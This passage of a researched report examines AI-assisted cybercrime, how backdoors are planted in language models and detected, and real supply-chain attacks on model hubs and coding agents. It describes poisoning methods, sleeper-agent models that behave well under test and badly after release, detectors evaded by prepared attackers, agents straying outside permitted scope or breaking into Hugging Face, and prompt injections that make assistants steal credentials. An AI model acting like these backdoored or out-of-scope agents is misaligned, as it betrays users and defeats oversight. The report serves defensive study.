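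Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods tend to spread, so if AI were giving ordinary criminals a large advantage, someone would be selling tutorials and tools based on it, as people already do for spam websites. This is a reasonable argument about 2025. But successful criminals have good reasons to keep quiet, and the amount of discussion is hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues take the decline in talk about criminal AI products as a sign that the products were not very useful, yet they suggest that talk about automated articles declined because people had got the method working and no longer needed to discuss it.

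Their data also end on 10 December 2025, before the Aur0ra intrusions, the retailer campaign and the offer of an AI hacking tool to 50 free testers. They had expected products like that tool to appear if AI was working. They said a major change might come in 2026.

Sophos's repeated checks of criminal forums give some idea of the trend. Its first study, in November 2023, found a lot of scepticism. A year later, its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* found a slight shift. By June 2026 opinion was divided. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that discussion increased after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, but many forum members thought corporate executives were "overreacting".

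Recovered files, such as the logs Talos studied, come from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may use AI better. Claims in the files can also be exaggerated. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a project that tested more than 70 ways of hiding malware from security software. Notes generated within the project recorded growing success, but the test data Sophos had did not support them.

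The logs also help explain why forum members complained about jailbreaks while attackers elsewhere got help easily. Developers can learn to recognise a popular prompt, but not a false claim of permission. Someone who gets help by making such a claim may also not think of it as a jailbreak worth posting.

AI developers see whole conversations, but only those of their own customers, and only when they catch the misuse. They have mixed incentives to report misuse, because a report shows that the company is vigilant and its model is powerful, but also that the model helped criminals.

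Much of this evidence could only have come from security companies, which investigate real intrusions, but they also sell protection and benefit when customers are worried. Hughes and colleagues warn that such companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and the RUSI commentary makes a similar complaint about security marketing. Criminal sellers also exaggerate, and a company that counts their advertisements repeats the exaggeration. Academics also have preferences. Hughes and colleagues dismiss some of the more extreme AI scenarios as science fiction, and their results depend heavily on how they interpreted the posts.

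Better evidence would come from a representative sample of break-ins in which investigators recorded whether the attacker used AI and what difference it made. This would be hard because finished malware may contain no sign that AI wrote it, as with VoidLink.

### Experiments with and without AI

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can give the same task to people with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial carried out at RAND, a research organisation, for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

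AI made little measurable difference in the trial. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. The groups were fairly small, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

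The result was soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a program stopped responding.

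The test included no novices, so it shows what the agent could do but not how many beginners would be able to use it. One model also saved time by building on another's earlier progress. More importantly, the challenges had no defenders who might notice the attack and respond. Even so, people using the chatbots of 2025 had struggled with these tasks for up to eight hours. A conclusion about novices that was sound in December 2025 may therefore have been out of date by April 2026.

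The UK AI Security Institute found that AI models are getting steadily better at longer attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. Each generation did better than the last with the same amount of computing. Letting a model generate 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, which costs the operator more money but requires no extra skill.

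The newest experiment, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), tested people working with an AI agent. The researchers recruited 40 people and matched them in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, which the researchers picked partly because it did not often refuse to help with authorised testing. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in identical copies of a network. Points ranged from one for finding minor information to eight for taking complete control of a machine.

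| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, a statistically significant difference. Working alone, the agent did well on the internet-facing part of the network but did not get past it, while most people using the same agent did. They often redirected it when it got stuck or chose a poor target. That suggests human guidance still matters, but Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once, and a stronger model might not need the help.

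Everyone in the experiment got into the outer part of the network, even without AI, so probably none of them was a complete beginner. The results are therefore better evidence of what AI does for a moderately skilled intruder than for a beginner. Going outside the permitted area is a serious fault in a professional test, but a criminal has no such limits and would mainly worry about being noticed.

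Studies differ on whether AI helps beginners or experts more. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) examined reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. With AI, novices understood programs about as well as experts. AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, because it reported too many that didn't exist.

*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI agents helped experienced teams considerably in a three-day hacking contest, but less skilled teams did worse with them. The comparison covered 120 teams with agents and 958 without. It was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Hack The Box, which ran the contest, sells training and so benefits from the finding that skill still matters.

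Some of the disagreement may come from differences between tasks. AI can explain an unfamiliar program to a beginner, but the beginner may not recognise a false lead. That is less of a problem in challenges like RAND's, where an agent can test an exploit and see at once whether it worked, than in a real company's network, where nobody tells the attacker which weakness is worth pursuing.

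## How is a backdoor put into a model, and can it be found?

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to change the model's parameters, either directly or by controlling some of its training data. Most of the attackers described so far left the parameters unchanged. Researchers have planted backdoors at every stage of development, sometimes with very little data. They can also find many of these backdoors, but mostly in small models with simple triggers, and an attacker who knows how a detection method works may be able to defeat it.

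### How a model learns to respond to a trigger

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit the examples it receives. Suppose a few examples contain an unusual signal and show a behaviour the attacker wants, while the rest contain neither. The model can fit all of them by learning a conditional rule, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Trigger in the Haystack* as:

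p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_b(y | x) if it does not

Here p(y | x) is the probability of output y given input x, p_t is the attacker's target behaviour and p_b is the model's baseline behaviour. The ordinary examples don't discourage the target behaviour, because they never contain the trigger.

Research on these attacks usually starts from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), although *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding a trojan in a neural network in 2013. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side. One does the job the user wants, and the other overrides the first one's output when it detects the trigger. An attacker who can't add a second network can train a single one to do both jobs.

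Researchers first backdoored a program that reads handwritten digits by adding images with a small mark and a false label to its training data. The backdoored program misread 0.48% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for a normally trained one. When the mark was present, it gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 99% of the time. A backdoored program for recognising US traffic signs misread more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a note stuck on it, and the program identified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

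Researchers found groups of artificial neurons in the traffic-sign network that became active only when the sticker was there. Backdoors in language models seem to be more spread out. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Different internal features detected the trigger, carried the signal onward and kept track of the new language. The features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so a defender who finds them may still be unable to turn the backdoor off.

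Gu and colleagues then imagined a customer who downloads the US traffic-sign network and retrains its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs.

| Starting point for the Swedish network | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, response to the trigger amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

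Retraining weakened the backdoor without removing it. The backdoored network did slightly better than the clean one on ordinary signs, so a customer who compared scores would have chosen it. The 25% drop in accuracy in the paper's summary comes from the amplified version, which also did worse on ordinary signs.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

Developers test a model on the kinds of input they expect, and a well-chosen trigger isn't among them. Trying every trigger is impractical. One small model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 119 trillion three-token sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take nearly four years, and somebody would still have to recognise the bad answer.

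Besides phrases, possible triggers include combinations of ordinary topics, dates, the user's language or location, and the tools an agent can use (Matsuoka, 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*). Because access to a tool can be a trigger, a model that passes every test in a chat window may behave differently once a company connects it to e-mail.

Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers, which helps defenders because a search may only need to find something close to the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random parts of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, though some larger models needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also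 worked, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered.

### Editing a finished model

An attacker who has a copy of a model can edit its parameters directly instead of poisoning its training data. In 2023, the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J, the open-weight model that the original WormGPT ran on, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how the company used a published technique to overwrite that single fact. The company then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, a public library of models, from an account named after GPT-J's developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing.

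According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the page had a notice saying it was not the real EleutherAI, but the notice didn't mention that the model was rigged. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

Huynh and Hardouin argue that standard tests can hardly detect such an edit, but their evidence is weak. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark that concerns toxic language and would not reveal a false answer about the moon landing however clumsy the edit was. The demonstration also had no secret trigger, since anyone who asked the question got the false answer. Mithril had a commercial interest in the problem because it was about to launch a product for proving where a model came from. Still, the demonstration showed how easily someone can alter a model and pass it on under a familiar name.

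Researchers have since used direct edits to plant behaviours that do need a trigger. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes doing this by changing a small part of a model's parameters. The results varied with the model and the procedure.

### Poisoning text from the web

Few people can edit a popular model before its release, but anyone can publish text that a developer may later collect for training. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The paper is a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

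The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

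With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but the attack failed with only 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest model's training data was:

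250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That much text would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public training dataset, or roughly 1,700 times the share that worked here. Publishing enough text therefore doesn't look like the hard part. However, Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have caught them.

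The backdoor in these runs only made the models produce gibberish after a rare phrase. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. The result is often taken to mean that 250 web pages can corrupt any chatbot, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model do something more harmful, such as write insecure code or send a customer's files to a stranger. It also doesn't show that the backdoor would survive post-training, because the researchers tested the models before that stage. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading models.

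An experiment that needed less compute gives some reason to think the pattern is more general. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. When they continued training on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

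### Poisoned feedback, and a trigger that works as a jailbreak

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training, and outside contractors supply some of the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 ordinary examples or 100,000. The results were similar when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

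This kind of backdoor doubles as a jailbreak. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) had already studied how a dishonest worker could plant one.

Developers often pay people to compare pairs of answers and mark the less harmful one. They use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If some workers favour harmful answers whenever a secret word is present, the reward model can learn to score those answers highly, and training on its scores can then teach the chatbot to produce them. The chatbot then answers harmful requests that contain the word, even on subjects the workers never touched, but still refuses harmful requests without it.

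Rando and Tramèr simulated this with Llama 2 models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, its accuracy at picking the less harmful answer fell from about 75% to 44%, so it preferred the more harmful one over half the time.

Getting the backdoor into the chatbot itself took about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, which Rando and Tramèr think may be impractical. About 3% was enough if the attacker targeted a single subject, or if the developer trained on the data twice. They suggest that this kind of training tolerates some dishonest choices because honest workers often disagree. Their setup favoured the attacker because it had no quality checks and let the same person write a prompt and judge the answers.

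Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts the model saw. Souly and colleagues, including Rando, later found that the number mattered more in pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning. The disagreement matters because an attacker who needs a fixed share, rather than a fixed number, must supply more poisoned data as datasets grow. The results may differ because the two papers studied different kinds of training. The earlier conclusion also rests partly on showing a model the same poisoned prompts twice, which probably teaches it less than new ones would.

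### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether later safety training would remove two backdoors that they had planted by fine-tuning. One made a model repeat a hostile sentence when a marker suggested that the model had been released to the public. The other made a model write safe code when the prompt gave one year and code with security flaws when it gave the next. Both imitate a model that behaves well while its developer is testing it and badly afterwards.

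According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. Larger models were more likely to keep them, according to Souly and colleagues.

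Safety training can correct only the behaviour that appears during training. A backdoored model already gives good answers when the trigger is absent, so there is little to correct. Adversarial training may stop the model from responding to inputs that only resemble the trigger, while it still responds to the exact trigger. This would explain why the backdoor became harder to find.

These backdoors came from deliberate fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the study whether one planted through web text would last as long. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on this question inconclusive. They cite an experiment in which gibberish backdoors from pre-training survived post-training, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size.

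### Microsoft's scanner

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually can't see its training data and doesn't know what behaviour to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for this situation. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor.

The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger. The scanner then picks out fragments that keep recurring, places each one in front of a few simple questions and calculates a score:

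L = γA + δH + ζD

A measures how strongly the model connects the question to the fragment while processing them. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. D measures the probability the model still gives its normal answer. The Greek letters set the weight of each part. A real trigger should give a low L, so the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring fragments on further questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

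The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including 45 they had made themselves. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would flag 1,000 clean models in a library of 100,000.

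The scanner's search needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but its final step used a separate test for each of the two behaviours in the study, one for repeated text and one for security flaws. Detecting the backdoor in the travel firm's chatbot, which gave a false refund link for one airline, might require a test that nobody had thought to write.

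Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who rents a model through an API can't scan it. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's central assumption on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This suggests that a model whose trigger is a topic may have no memorable phrase to leak, although the test did not run the full scanner.

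### Other ways of searching

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

Automated searches for inputs that cause the bad behaviour found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A simpler method, which tried words one at a time and ranked them by how often the behaviour appeared, did better. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, among about 24,000 random tokens, and tried each candidate in the position where they had trained the trigger. A real defender might not have the right word on the list, or the trigger might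 be a phrase or a topic.

A word that gets a model to give harmful answers may also have nothing to do with a backdoor. In one Llama model, the median random word got harmful answers 53% of the time. Hughes, Xing and colleagues could separate most of these words from planted triggers by measuring how the input affected the parameters behind the refusal, which requires full access to the model. They add that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and a defender could reject it without finding a trigger.

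Triggers based on meaning remain difficult to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the circumstances that set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Khilar's method checks a suspect model without running it. It compares the model's parameters with those of the trusted model it was made from, and measures how much fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token. A few clean fine-tuned versions show how much change is normal. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, the token that stood out most was part of the trigger.

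Khilar then took the attacker's role and trained eight models with new backdoors, adding a penalty for standing out on this measure. The method failed on all eight, while the backdoors worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. Neither Microsoft's scanner nor the word list in *ToxScreen* has a published test against an attacker who prepared for it this way, so their detection rates probably apply better to careless attackers than to careful ones.

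A detection rate also means little without the results for clean models. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* labelled four of five tampered models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", but it gave the same label to all 17 clean models, so that label did not distinguish tampered models from clean ones. The researchers had used these same models while developing the scanner.

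Some backdoors may be impossible to find by inspection. Khilar summarises proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who sets a model's parameters directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. The proofs cover simpler networks and image models, not LLMs. However, Kaneko, whom Khilar also cites, argues that an analyst should be able to reconstruct the trigger for a backdoor planted through poisoned data, because the trigger has to be simple enough for a model to learn from examples.

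### Removing a backdoor

Finding a trigger doesn't remove the behaviour it sets off. When Khilar restored every parameter that the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method had detected a trace of the trigger but had not found the mechanism that responds to it.

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it, but may miss variants. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the defender could use to repair the model. Pruning deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than the model's other behavior does.

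Hughes, Xing and colleagues found that removing parts of the network weakens some backdoors. When they removed half of the attention heads, components that relate the words of an input to one another, the average success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals fell from about 21% to 10%. This repair was only partial, and it did substantial damage to the models, which lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge.

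Backdoors that made a model's answers hostile in tone were harder to remove. Pruning half of the network reduced their success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge. Pruning 90% left the models doing no better than guessing on the knowledge test, yet the measured success rate rose to 61–81%. Another language model rated the tone, and its ratings of text from such badly damaged models may be unreliable.

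## Have attackers planted backdoors in AI models and tools in practice?

Attackers have hidden malware in model files and tampered with AI coding tools many times since 2024, and news reports call both "backdoors." But there is no publicly confirmed case of criminals using the kind of backdoor researchers plant in laboratories, which is trained into a model's parameters.

### Behaviour trained into a model

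The best-known altered model on a public site, PoisonGPT, was a company's demonstration. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's investigations and data from more than 625,000 customers, lists poisoned models as a threat. However, Sophos says the attacks happening now are on AI developers' tools, and considers most other AI-related threats emerging or largely proofs of concept.

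A finding from November 2025 suggests that a planted backdoor would be hard to confirm. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, to write code, and added details unrelated to the task. The model normally produced code with serious security flaws 19% of the time. When CrowdStrike told it the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27%. This looks like a weak trigger, but CrowdStrike had no evidence that anyone had planted it. The company thought the flaws were more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line.

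The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there are none. There is no public record of anyone running a backdoor scanner across a whole library of models. A victim may also never connect a bad answer to a planted trigger.

However, most criminals have little reason to train a backdoor into a model. Someone who can persuade a stranger to download a file can put a password stealer in it, which works as soon as the stranger runs the file. A backdoor helps the attacker only if the victim uses the model for something valuable and the trigger then appears.

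An intruder inside a model-sharing site could alter many models at once. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the largest such site. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reported no evidence that the agent had altered any public models. The intruder later turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing.

### Malware inside model files

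A model file mainly stores numbers, but some formats can also store instructions. One of these, pickle, is common among Python programmers. When someone loads a pickle file, the computer carries out any instructions in it, so an attack can succeed before the model answers any questions.

*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, a 2024 report by the software security company JFrog, reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. JFrog found one of them by automatically scanning new uploads. Loading that model connected the user's computer to an outside server and gave whoever ran the server control of the machine.

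The people behind it may have been researchers. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a nearly identical model from another account carried a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog set up a decoy computer with fake secrets and connected it to the attacker's server, but the attacker sent no commands before the connection closed a day later. Hugging Face blocked another model from the second account after several users reported it. JFrog took these users to be victims, but nobody has said publicly what they lost.

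In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. Their files used an unusual form of compression, and the data was damaged just after the malicious instructions. The scanner checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous instructions, so it failed on damaged files. A computer loading such a file runs the instructions in order, so it runs the malicious ones before it reaches the damage.

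These models also looked like an experiment. They did not imitate a popular model, and the standard loading function couldn't open them. ReversingLabs reported no victims. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of hearing about them and changed its scanner to examine damaged files.

Later counts of malicious models vary widely because they measure different things. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models as of April 2025. The company flags anything that could run code, whatever its author intended, so most of these models may be harmless. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, by the security researcher Düzgün (2026), reports a November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389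 public model repositories that found five malicious ones. That scan concentrated on hidden instructions and on programs appended to one type of file, so it does not show that the rest were clean.

By 2026, some of the malicious uploads were clearly criminal. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes a page that copied the one for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a script included with the files. On Windows, the script secretly downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts, and took screenshots.

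The page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, thinks someone almost certainly inflated that number. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The number of people who ran the script is unknown. HiddenLayer found the page on 7 May 2026, and Hugging Face removed it. Two weeks earlier, another account had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script.

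At least one attacker has used an AI agent to plant malware on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 published a fake Llama model on 24 November that contained a credential stealer instead of a model. Fourteen seconds later, the stealer ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, and JFrog, which discovered the campaign, found no sign of a real victim.

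Hugging Face scans every file whenever its owner changes something and warns users about unsafe ones (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). When JFrog studied the site in 2024, users could still download a file despite the warning. Hugging Face also developed safetensors, a format for storing a model's data without the risks of pickle, and added outside scanners from Protect AI in October 2024 and VirusTotal (2025) a year later.

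A safer format helps only if people use it for everything. The script on the fake OpenAI page was a separate file, so storing the model in a safer format would have made no difference. Scanners also tend to look for methods that attackers have already used. The agent's second fake model in November 2026 had no parameters, yet it triggered no warning.

### Triggers in the chat template

Three of the five models Düzgün found came closer than the other cases to a backdoor in the strict sense, because they responded to a trigger. The hidden behaviour was in the chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Users don't normally see this text, so an attacker who changes the template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

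The trigger in these three models, from an account called timdedid, was a common way of starting a question. When it appeared, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling the model to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the user had connected the model to an agent that could run commands. The script's purpose is unknown because nobody recovered what it would have installed.

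The other two models, from an account called Mir2k, could infect a computer only if the user ran a command. Each had a Windows program attached to the end of the model file, in a part that model-loading software doesn't read. Their templates were clean until 26 November, when the attacker changed both so that the model would begin every answer with the command. Anyone who copied that command into Windows would extract and start the hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam images, and mine cryptocurrency.

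People downloaded the five models 2,428 times. The title of Düzgün's article is wrong to count these downloads as victims, because one person may download a model several times and loading a model didn't by itself infect a computer. Copies of the Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November contained the program but not the instruction to run it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all five models, but that a copy of one remained on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

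Researchers demonstrated hidden instructions in chat templates in July 2025, 16 months before this scan. Such a backdoor is much easier to find and repair than one trained into the model, because a template is readable text that a user can replace without changing the parameters. Düzgün's scanner does this automatically.

### Tampering with the tools that agents use

Coding agents often have access to their users' passwords, so an attacker who changes an agent's instructions or add-ons can do a lot of damage without altering the model.

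In July 2025, an attacker added instructions to Amazon Q, an AI assistant that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. The instructions were for the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the attacker wanted to expose the company's "security theater".

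AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that an access token with overly broad permissions let the attacker change the extension's public source code. An automatic process then included the change in the next release. Amazon published that release on 17 July and didn't notice the problem until outside researchers reported it on 23 July, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). Amazon released a clean version the next day.

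The extension had nearly a million installations, but only people who had installed the July release were exposed. The attacker got destructive instructions into that official release, but AWS found that an error kept the code from running and that it changed no customer's systems. According to SC Media, the attacker claimed to have broken the code on purpose, as a warning. Outsiders can't verify that claim.

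A month later, attackers stole a large amount of data through Nx, a set of tools for building software. Developers were downloading it 4.6 million times a week from npm, a public library of code packages. The attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflow to steal its publishing token, then released malicious versions on 26 August. Strumpflohner, writing on behalf of the Nx project in *S1ngularity*, explains that these versions stayed available for four hours.

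The malware searched each developer's computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, with help from AI tools the developer had already installed, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, call this one of the first documented attacks of its kind. They work for Socket, a security company whose automated scanner flagged the packages. The attackers tampered with an ordinary package and used it to instruct whichever agent they found. They did not alter the AI tools, so the backdoor was not in Claude or the other agents.

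The malware posted what it stole in public repositories on GitHub. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package* cites the security company Wiz, which found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files there. Two days after the first attack, the attackers used stolen tokens to make some victims' private repositories public. Some victims had never chosen to install the malicious versions. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the project's editor extension, Nx Console, had installed them automatically.

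In 2026, attackers compromised the Nx Console extension. Sophos reports that the altered version collected Anthropic API keys and credentials for GitHub, Amazon's cloud, the password manager 1Password and other services. It thinks the attack was part of a wider campaign linked to a group called TeamPCP. Sophos does not say how many victims there were, but an extension of this kind can access most of what a developer works on.

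In another 2026 campaign, SANDWORM_MODE, attackers published at least 19 npm packages with names resembling those of real developer tools, including AI coding tools. The packages added a malicious server to the tools the user's AI assistant could use. Instructions hidden in the server got the assistant to collect the user's login keys and cloud credentials and send them to the attackers. This was prompt injection, but it could continue as long as the server stayed installed.

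Attackers have also published their own malicious add-ons, without breaking into anyone's project. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and its users can download add-ons called skills from a site called ClawHub. The security company Acronis identified 575 malicious skills there, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*. The skills looked like useful tools but installed programs that steal data, control the computer or mine cryptocurrency. Two of the 13 accounts involved had published 533 of the skills, so most came from a few prolific attackers. The total doesn't show how many people's computers were infected.

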